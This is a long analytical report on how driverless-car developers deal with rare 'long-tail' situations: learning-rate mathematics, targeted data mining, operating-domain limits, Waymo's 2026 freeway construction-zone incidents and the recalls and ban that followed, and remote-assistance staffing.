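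If a driverless car could do the same, the number of unseen kinds would matter much less. In the 10,000-kind world, after a million miles, the car meets a surprise every 10,100 miles. If it recognises 99 percent of surprises as unusual, and slowing or stopping prevents harm in 99 percent of those, only about 2 percent of surprises would do harm. That is one every 510,000 miles, a lower rate than any amount of repair work in that first million miles could have achieved. Human drivers, by comparison, are in a reported crash about every 300,000 miles.

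The result is sensitive to both percentages. If each were 90 percent, there would be a harmful surprise every 53,000 miles. Recognising a surprise is hard for software because, as Koopman points out, machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations missing from their training. A car that confidently misreads a scene may not slow down. Waymo's validation layer, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, offers some protection without having to recognise the situation. It can still fail if it receives wrong information about the scene.

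Waymo's record appears to support this reply to Koopman. If its cars had met a surprise every 10,000 miles and crashed each time, they would have crashed 100 times per million miles, about 30 times the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Their reported injury rates are well below the human benchmarks, so surprises must be much rarer than that or mostly harmless. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because there could still be a deadly kind of surprise that the cars have not yet met. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that developers cannot ignore the chance that substantial risk will remain after deployment, even if they find technical ways to handle a heavy tail of rare situations.

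Stopping in traffic has its own risks, and it works much less well when many cars need to stop at once. The formula treats each mile as independent, but a power cut can put a whole fleet in the same unexpected situation simultaneously. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and snarled traffic across San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout. One stopped car is usually a nuisance that remote staff can sort out, but hundreds can block the streets that emergency crews need.

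## Training the system on rare situations

A car that slowed down for everything unfamiliar would hold up traffic, so developers also train the software on rare situations. How much this can lower the failure rate depends on how quickly a learning system improves at handling situations that are rare in its training data.

### The improvement loop

The loop begins when an event marks a moment as difficult, such as the safety driver taking over or the car braking hard. Difficult moments can also come from cars driven by people. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) mentions Tesla's idea of "shadow mode", which compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done and uses the differences to pick out rare events.

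One clip is too little to train on, so engineers search the logs for more like it. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Mobileye automates this search with an AI agent called Meteor. In one example, Meteor hypothesized that the software needed to see a head, a torso and legs, and so gave too little weight to people partly hidden by bulky clothing or other objects. Meteor then searched for clips matching phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the software does much worse on those clips than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the clips on for training. Otherwise, the original failure was probably a fluke, such as a single odd frame.

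The clips also need labels. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 20,000 difficult clips from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car developer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored at least 5, confirming 82 percent. An odd object counted only if it changed how the car drove. For example, a pedestrian with a disco ball would count if the car had to brake or steer around them. Gemini then drafted an explanation of each decision and judged how risky the alternatives would have been. Reviewers agreed with 85 percent of the explanations but only 76 percent of the risk judgements, and they corrected or removed the rest.

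If a company's own cars have recorded too few examples, engineers can reconstruct scenes from other people's video. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) produced 4,244 training and testing scenes from dashcam video of roadworks in 17 American cities, without sending out sensor-equipped cars. Dashcam video doesn't show distances directly, so the method matched its frames to street-level photographs with known locations. It then used the matches to calculate the car's path and the positions of nearby cones, signs and vehicles.

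Engineers then add the new clips to the training data, often making them much more common than they are in real driving, and retrain the software. They test the new version both on the situation they wanted to fix and on situations the old version already handled, because fixing one problem can make the software worse at something else, which is called a regression. If the new version passes, the company releases it to the fleet and repeats the process when the cars encounter another difficult situation.

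### Why learning slows in the tail

A neural network learns in many small steps, each adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on a batch of examples. A situation missing from the batch has no effect on that step. With 1,000 clips in a batch, a one-in-a-million situation appears about once in 1,000 steps.

Liu and Feng call the resulting problem the "curse of rarity": the few useful examples get buried under ordinary ones. They define the rarity r of critical events by their share of the data, so that a share of one in a million gives r = 6. They then compare two ways to estimate the gradient, one from all the data and one that counts only the contributions of critical events. Under their assumptions:

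Variance from all the data ≥ 10ʳ × variance from critical events alone

At r = 6, the ordinary data make the variance at least a million times larger, and so the random error about 1,000 times larger. According to Liu and Feng, the usual methods for rebalancing data work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one.

The theorem requires ordinary driving to contribute nothing to the gradient on average, which is plausible only once the network has mastered ordinary driving. It also requires gradients to be typically the same size for critical and ordinary events, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible at the start of training. So the factor of 10ʳ is unlikely to be exact at any stage. They say neither condition has to hold strictly for the variance to grow steeply with rarity, which seems right.

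*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) derives how fast the error should fall as data accumulate. Suppose rare situation i has probability pᵢ. After T training examples it has appeared about pᵢT times, and each appearance pushes the network in the same direction. Common situations often have several right answers, since a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the log records only the one the driver chose. These choices push the network back and forth at random, so their total effect grows only as √T. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows as pᵢ√T. The network learns the situation once T reaches about 1/pᵢ², so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

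Now let the frequencies fall as i^(−β), where β is greater than 1 and a smaller β means a heavier tail. Once the network has learned every situation up to number i, its remaining error ε is the combined probability of the rest. Leaving out constants:

ε ≈ i^(1−β), so pᵢ ≈ ε^(β/(β−1))

T ≈ 1/pᵢ² ≈ ε^(−2β/(β−1))

ε ≈ T^(−(β−1)/2β)

At β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1. Ten times the data then cuts the error by about a fifth, since 10^(−0.1) is 0.79. Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the data.

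| Case | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times as much |
| β = 1.25, if one example were enough to learn from | 0.2 | 37% | 32 times as much |
| β = 2 | 0.25 | 44% | 16 times as much |
| Classical learning theory | 1 | 90% | Twice as much |

The row for learning from one example shows how much of the slowness comes from noise. If the system could learn a situation from a single appearance, T would need to reach only about 1/pᵢ, and the exponent would double to 0.2. Noise therefore halves the exponent. The rest of the slowness comes from waiting for rare situations to appear at all, which is the problem Koopman described.

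The derivation uses a network with one hidden layer. Ninety percent of its examples are of a single common kind, each labeled by a coin flip with one of two equally correct answers. Each rare example has its own arbitrary answer, so learning one doesn't help the network learn another. That is the most doubtful assumption, because a network that has learned to brake for a deer should find it easier to learn to brake for a cow. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect that deeper networks do even worse, but they don't prove it. They chose β = 1.25 as an example of a heavy tail rather than measuring it in traffic, and it gives an exponent close to those they cite for large language models.

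Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that collecting more data isn't enough. On the day the derivation appeared, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presented Meteor and Genario, a generator of synthetic scenes, as the company's answer to the problem. Mobileye reported no measured gains from either. The algebra is correct given the assumptions, but only experiments can show how closely real driving systems follow it.

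### Scaling laws measured on driving

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on 10,000 to 4 million driving clips. The average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's fell with an exponent of 0.188. Ten times the data removed about 35 percent of the error, and halving the error took about 40 times the data. With an exponent of 0.1, halving it would take about 1,000 times the data.

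This was an open-loop test, which compares a planned path with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car and must deal with the results of its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in their closed-loop tests. Safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. The difference between the open-loop and closed-loop results is only suggestive, because there were just 100 closed-loop scenes and they did not fully match the open-loop ones.

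Waymo's own study was more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Prediction error fell as a power of the computing budget C, down to a constant:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is the error that remains no matter how large the budget is. Closed-loop failures also fell as the budget grew. A failure meant that the simulated car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

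The constant matters for safety because scaling up the same recipe would never get below it. Some of it may reflect real unpredictability, such as whether a pedestrian will turn left or right. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that most of it comes from their limited dataset, overlapping clips and simplified description of each scene, all of which a developer could improve. They also warn that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop failures.

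For the best results, a tenfold increase in computing power required a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same computing power, and needed more data. One explanation the researchers offer is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to see the less common kinds. For example, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 hours of driving that NVIDIA collected in over ten countries. The car was just keeping its lane in 91.8 percent of the selected data.

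These laws mostly measure average error, so none of their exponents describes how fast crashes become rarer. A model can lower its average error by driving a little more smoothly on ordinary roads while still failing every time it encounters a flood.

### What the remedies have achieved

The case for a very large customer fleet, the approach most closely associated with Tesla, is that customers do the driving and encounter rare events at no extra cost to the company. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each covered the average driver's 31 miles a day, the fleet would encounter a once-in-100-million-miles event two or three times a day, compared with about once every six months for Waymo's driverless cars.

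The company still has to recognise the event and upload it. Shadow mode can flag a disagreement between the software and the driver, but the driver may have been wrong, or both choices may have been fine. Nobody sees what the software's choice would have led to, because the human was driving. Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of Tesla's method, so there is no test set or baseline to judge it by. Using the exponents above, a thousand times as much data would remove about half the error if the exponent is 0.1, and nearly three-quarters if it is 0.188.

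A fleet can also learn from the drivers around it. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their model learned as much from ten miles of watching other road users as from two or three miles of the car's own driving.

Researchers have published measured results for the other remedies. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic data on NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a model that combines language reasoning with path planning. The scores in the table use different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

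| Remedy | Test set | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted mining (Zheng and colleagues) | Two weak scenario types, open-loop | Normal share of these types in 2 million clips | 10–17% less error with twice the examples, 23–33% less with four times |
| Reconstructed dashcam scenes (Ghosh and colleagues) | 512 roadworks scenes, open-loop | Same planner without this training | 65% less sideways error |
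| Synthetic camera views (Liu and colleagues) | 53 rare events, closed-loop | Score of 0.716 after training on 10,000 random trajectories | 0.748 |
| Reasoning labels (Huang and colleagues) | Held-out difficult clips, open-loop | Score of 64.98 without the labels | 73.09 |

Targeted mining seems to give the most improvement for the effort. Li Auto's researchers kept the total amount of data fixed and changed only the mix. By their scaling law, doubling the dataset would remove about 12 percent of the average error, and quadrupling it about 23 percent. They got similar gains in two weak scenario types by adding a few hundred or a few thousand clips instead of millions. But both types, judging by their labels, involve side roads. A developer also can't mine a situation that nobody has recorded.

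*OpenLongTail* starts with real footage of rare events, filmed from the front of a car, and uses a video model to generate what the side cameras would have seen. Before any extra training, Alpamayo R1 scored 0.534 and collided in 58.8 percent of the tests. Training on 10,000 random trajectories raised the score to 0.716 and cut collisions to 11.1 percent, so about 85 percent of the total gain in score came from data that nobody had selected for rarity. Adding the synthetic views produced the rest of the gain and cut collisions to zero. However, most of the collision rates look like fractions of 18, so that last drop may be only about two collisions. Training on real footage from all the cameras scored slightly higher, at 0.764, which suggests that generated views are a good substitute when a company has only dashcam video.

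Reasoning models are meant to use general knowledge to work out what to do in scenes unlike any in the driving data, but general knowledge alone is not enough. On *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69 percent of the multiple-choice geometry questions correctly but placed objects correctly only 2.4 percent of the time. The newer Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on this dataset, scored 50.45 for planning, below every model that had. Unfamiliar cameras may explain part of that gap.

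Training on explanations helped more than writing them while driving. Huang and colleagues trained the same planner with and without labels describing the scene, the decision and the alternatives. The labels raised its score by eight points and brought its path 20 percent closer to the human driver's, even though the planner wrote no explanations during the test. A version that wrote out its reasoning before deciding scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a similar model that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel about 30 metres.

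Half of that planning score, before penalties for collisions and leaving the road, depends on how closely the planner's driving resembles the human driver's. The test also replays other road users' recorded movements regardless of what the car does, so it can't show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes.

### Why a bad habit can survive retraining

Engineers change an end-to-end network's behaviour by giving it examples, but examples of rare situations may have too little influence. Training usually minimises the average error, so a failure counts according to how often it occurs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist in the road. Suppose such scenes make up one clip in a million and the error on each is 1,000 times the average. Together they contribute only a thousandth of the total error, so the software could get every one wrong with little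 effect on the average.

A network may also learn the wrong lesson from new examples, such as stopping when the surrounding cars stop without learning why they stopped. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or causal confusion. Suppose engineers add 1,000 clips of cars stopping for school buses, and in nearly all of them the car ahead stops too. The network can fit these clips by stopping whenever the car ahead does. It would then drive past a stopped bus when the road ahead is empty, or when other drivers are illegally passing the bus. More clips of the same kind would reinforce the habit. The violations that continued in Austin after Waymo's update could have a cause like this, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

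To find out, engineers need tests in which the cues disagree, such as a bus with its lights flashing while other cars drive past, or traffic queuing beside a bus with its lights off. Mobileye's version of this idea, called scenario boosting, trains against the worst average error across named scenarios:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the maximum over scenarios s of the average error on variations of s

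Taking the maximum stops common driving from hiding a rare failure. Averaging over many variations of each scenario keeps one mislabelled frame from dominating the training. The method still depends on whether Meteor can name the scenario and find or generate realistic variations of it.

The test clips must also come from different places than the training clips, because otherwise a network could do well on the test by memorizing streets. Naumann and colleagues therefore kept the training and test regions completely separate.

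Developers need a separate score for each kind of situation, because performance can get worse in one kind while the average stays the same. When Liu and colleagues added clips from Waymo to their synthetic training data, Alpamayo's average score stayed at 0.748. Its scores improved for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but its score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699, and collisions returned there. The original data had 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, and the Waymo clips had none.

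Even if the system handles 300 independent variations without a failure, the 3/n rule gives only 95 percent confidence that the habit survives in no more than about 1 percent of such cases. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week could still pass ten of them illegally. For a rule this definite, a hand-written check outside the network may be a better safeguard than more examples. Ghosh and colleagues found some support for this in closed-loop tests on roadworks, where a learned planner with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5, a purely rule-based planner 53.0 and the best purely learned planner 32.7. None of the learned planners had trained on those roadworks scenes, so the tests showed how they handled an unfamiliar situation.

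## Restricting where and when the car drives

While engineers retrain the software to handle a rare situation, the company can avoid driving its cars where and when that situation is most likely. These limits lower the failure rate even if the software stays the same, and they can take effect within hours. After the April 2026 flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation" the same day.

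### Writing the limits

Operating limits are most useful when written as a list of conditions that a person or a computer can check. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups these conditions into road layout, environment (such as weather and light) and moving elements, which include other traffic and the car's own speed. The table shows limits, with invented values, that a developer might write for a first service in a suburb.

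| Condition | Limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 50 square miles of mapped suburb | Position on the map |
| Roads | Paved streets, no freeways | Map |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Wheel sensors |
| Rain and snow | Less than 8 mm of rain an hour, no snow | Forecasts, weather stations, the car's sensors |
| Visibility | Sensors can see at least 70 metres | Cameras and lidar |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Clock |
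| Closures | No road with planned closures | Notices from the city and state |

Some of these conditions depend on each other. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph, 61 metres from 45 mph and 120 metres from 65 mph. If fog cuts the sensors' range to 70 metres, the car can stop in time at 45 mph but not at 65 mph. A single visibility limit for every road would therefore be too strict on side streets or too loose on freeways.

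Detailed limits allow more trips but require more evidence. Five types of road, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations, and the developer needs test results for each one it allows.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A car rarely has to detect the edge of its service area, because the routing software never plans a trip across it. Weather, smoke and road closures are harder to avoid because they can appear mid-trip. If a storm is forecast, the company can stop sending cars out before it arrives. The car's sensors have to detect bad weather that wasn't forecast, for instance from lidar pulses bouncing off raindrops or wheels starting to slip.

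The car has to act before it reaches a limit, because getting off the road takes time. Suppose the limit is 8 mm of rain an hour and the rate is rising by 0.5 mm an hour every minute. On a freeway with exits three miles apart, a car at 60 mph may need three minutes to get off, so it should head for an exit once the rain reaches 6.5 mm an hour.

If there is plenty of warning, the company can stop accepting trips and let its cars finish the ones under way. With less warning, a car can change its route or take the next exit. If it can't continue at all, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. That is hardest on a freeway, especially if roadworks have closed the shoulder. Very sensitive triggers for these responses strand passengers.

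### What each exclusion removes and costs

Suppose customers in a city request a million trips a year. Of these, 800,000 are 5 miles long and use only streets. The other 200,000 each cover 5 miles of streets and 10 miles of freeway. Ninety percent of trips are in dry weather, 8 percent in heavy rain and 2 percent in snow. The next table gives invented rates of harmful failures per million miles.

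| Hazard | Streets, dry | Streets, heavy rain | Streets, snow | Freeways, dry | Freeways, heavy rain | Freeways, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stepping into the road | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roadworks and closures | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Standing water | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ice and hidden lane markings | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 100 |

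If the company accepted every trip, its cars would drive 7 million miles and have 35 harmful failures, or 5 per million miles. Each exclusion below removes whole trips, including the street portion of a freeway trip.

| Excluded | Trips lost | Failures removed | Remaining failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Snow | 20,000 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Freeways in heavy rain or snow | 20,000 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
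| Heavy rain | 80,000 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Snow and heavy rain | 100,000 | 17 | 2.9 |
| Freeways | 200,000 | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| Everything except dry streets | 280,000 | 27.8 | 2.0 |

Excluding snow removes about a quarter of the failures but only 2 percent of the trips. Excluding freeways removes more than twice as many failures but ten times as many trips. Some of the failures disappear because the cars drive less, which is why the last column matters. Customers who can't get a ride may drive themselves through the snow, and the company's figures won't include any crashes they have.

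If the target were 3 failures per million miles, excluding snow and heavy rain would meet it with the fewest lost trips of any option in the table. But the resulting rate of 2.9 averages 2 on streets and 5 on freeways, so freeway driving would still miss the target. A developer that applied the target separately to each kind of road and weather could keep only dry streets, and would lose 280,000 trips. Roadworks would cause a quarter of the remaining failures on those streets.

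In practice, the developer would know least about the conditions it most wants to exclude. Across both kinds of road, these cars would fail 64 times per million miles in snow, yet a 10,000-mile winter test would still finish without a failure about half the time.

### Waymo's expansion and Tesla's boundaries

Waymo began in easy conditions. In 2017, it started testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb with wide streets and little rain. Over the next several years, it expanded where and when the cars could drive.

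| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the public in the Phoenix suburbs |
| December 2022 | Rides to Phoenix's main airport, at first through a nearby rail station |
| August 2023 | Permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles open to anyone with the app |
| November 2025 | Public freeway rides around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles |
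| January 2026 | Rides to San Francisco International Airport |

Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the Bay Area service reached from San Francisco to San Jose by July 2026. Waymo later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the whole service covers 15 cities and that Waymo expands through closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, perhaps because some contain more than one city.

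If a company relaxes one limit at a time, its engineers can more easily see why failures have increased. If it adds freeways and snow in the same month, they may struggle to separate the two effects. Snow is among the last conditions Waymo has taken on. In 2025 it announced plans for Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis, where a service that shut down whenever it snowed would lose many winter days.

Tesla aims for a car that can drive anywhere, relying on cameras and learned behaviour instead of a detailed map of each city. The software it sells to customers already works on most kinds of road, because a supervising driver handles whatever it can't. But when Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025, it kept the cars within part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. The service closed overnight, could stop in bad weather and did not go to the airport. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive,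 had said the cars would avoid intersections they might not handle well. When Tesla opened a service in the Bay Area in July, it put a person in the driver's seat.

A general system may make each new city cheaper to add, but the company still needs evidence from each city before it removes the safety driver.

### The freeway incidents of 2026

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the public rides began, according to a company spokesperson quoted by Paoletto. Freeways have few of the hazards of city streets, but mistakes at freeway speeds are more dangerous because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25 mph.

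The first documented problems came in April 2026, five months after the public launch, when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo's June recall report describes one such incident on April 11 and five on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so in principle Waymo could have kept its cars away by updating their maps. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

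On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Barmann quotes a post by one passenger, who described a car that "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo found that its software could fail to recognise a construction zone or prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The company restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and its safety board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars.

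The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29.

Waymo's recall report says the return to freeways began on June 25, but the press dates it to late July. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported on July 29 that the cars were coming back. Barmann adds that service resumed first in Phoenix and was due to resume in Los Angeles and the Bay Area within days. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers.

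The update did not solve the problem. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass the Highway Patrol's rolling roadblock, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

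California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, and the order became public on November 17. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). He pointed to the workers in the construction zones and said that restrictions and corrections had already followed the May incidents.

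Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on surface streets continued, and Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. KQED reports that the California order also covers testing, which may mean only testing without a safety driver.

On November 19 Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, this one covering 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the incidents behind the recall caused no collisions or injuries. As of November 30 Waymo was still developing a remedy. Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has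 set no date for a decision.

### Whether the June update helped

Waymo's June report lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and mentions others without giving their number. The November recall lists 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rate per day was similar before and after the update. The rate per mile may have fallen because the fleet had grown, but checking that would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

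The incidents also came in clusters, because the cars share the same software. The 13 spring incidents occurred on just three days, or about one day in every 13. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have needed about 76 days without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before, to be 95 percent confident that its update had at least halved the frequency of such days. The cars had been back for only about 63 days when October began, so even an August and September without an incident would not have been enough.

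When one car enters a closure, the company can block that stretch of road for all the others. Doing this faster might have prevented some of the incidents. On November 5, it might have kept the second and third cars off that part of Route 101, if they were far enough behind the first.

The restrictions let Waymo stop freeway driving quickly in May and November while most of its service continued. But each time, the company or the regulator acted only after cars had entered places where people were working. Waymo could have reopened freeways more gradually, perhaps starting with hours when few crews close lanes. That would have kept many daytime airport trips while the company collected evidence, though it would not have helped with emergencies or daytime closures.

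### Hazards inside the boundary

A company can use a map to keep its cars away from planned closures, but the map can't show a closure that police set up a minute ago. If 80 percent of closures are planned and the map includes 95 percent of those, the cars would still have to recognise the other 24 percent of all closures by themselves. Keeping the cars off freeways doesn't remove this problem, because city streets also have roadworks, floods and officers directing traffic.

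Restrictions also slow learning. Once a company excludes freeways, its driverless cars no longer encounter freeway closures, so the company has to learn about them from simulation and a smaller number of test cars with safety drivers.

Waymo has defended its record by citing 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures are good evidence about the streets where its cars have done most of their driving, but Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Even a crash rate that included freeways could hide a problem there. If a company's cars had one serious failure per million miles over 100 million street miles, then failed ten times as often over a million freeway miles, the overall rate would rise by only 9 percent.

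## Using remote staff for situations the car cannot resolve

Operating limits keep a driverless car away from many hard situations, but it can still come to a road closure or a dark traffic light that its software can't interpret. It can then ask remote assistance staff for help. Their help can prevent a failure without new training data, but staff sometimes answer wrongly or too late, which can cause a failure.

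### From the question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. If the software can't determine which lane the cones close, it sends a question to an agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what led up to the question.

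A remote agent might only need to mark a lane as closed. For harder problems, the agent can propose a path around an obstacle or ask the car to use a particular lane. The car's software checks each suggestion against what the sensors currently detect, and can delay or refuse it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. If remote help can't get a stopped car moving, Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

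Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, and six other companies described how they use remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo wrote that its agents answer within seconds on average, including the time they spend looking at the scene. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so there are far more requests than human answers.

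The companies also plan for cases where remote staff don't respond. One of Aurora's trucks, for example, should then carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

### Advice and remote driving

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Markey that their remote staff can advise a car but cannot drive it. Waymo said the same, except that it has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

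Tesla goes further by letting its staff nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, take direct control. They can do this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot exceed 10 mph. Unlike a safety driver, they therefore can't correct a mistake at normal driving speed.

Tesla allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Aurora rules it out, reasoning that if its own staff can't steer a truck remotely, an intruder can't either.

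Connection delays are also a bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report based on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. The report raises the same concern about advice, but less convincingly. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Both delays are short compared with the seconds an agent needs to understand a scene, and the car does its own emergency braking.

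### What the published figures count

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Cruise released the most detailed figures about a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The Cruise figures in this table come from Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, and the rest come from the letters.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
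|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | One session every 4 to 5 miles | All sessions, including those the car opened before it was certain it needed help |
| Cruise, 2023 | 2–4% of time on the road | Time with a session open, whether or not anyone was giving advice |
| Cruise, 2023 | One assistant per 15–20 driverless cars | Staffing, which gives no direct measure of workload |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 agents and more than 3,000 cars | Agents on duty worldwide, including the emergency team, and the whole fleet |
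| Motional, 2022 to 2026 | From about 90% to about 6% | The share of remote interactions that concerned unusual static obstacles |

Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, quoting CNBC, adds that many sessions ended before a person looked at them, and that staff answered more than 98 percent within three seconds. Tesla says its remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto but doesn't say how many there are. Zoox doesn't either, but it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

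Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a car takes 18 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4 percent of that is about 22 to 43 seconds per session. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would have had a session open 30 to 80 percent of the time.

Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per agent, far more than at Cruise, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any given time. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 miles an hour. At an average of 15 mph, that means about 1,600 cars are moving at once, or 23 per agent.

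The staffing figures also don't show that Waymo's cars ask for help less often than Cruise's did. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The real number must be lower, since agents take breaks and have other duties, but staffing alone doesn't show how much lower.

This help costs little. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. At a hypothetical cost of $30 an hour, that is 88 cents a trip.

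### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy staff equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. As an illustration, suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and each asks for help once an hour, for 30 seconds:

3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 people busy on average

A company would need more than 25 people on duty because requests arrive unevenly. The next table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula which assumes that requests arrive at random and answer times vary around the average.

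| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

Ten spare staff are enough to almost eliminate waiting on an ordinary day. But if something caused every car to need help once every five minutes, the company's 35 staff could not keep up, because answering every request promptly would keep 300 people busy.

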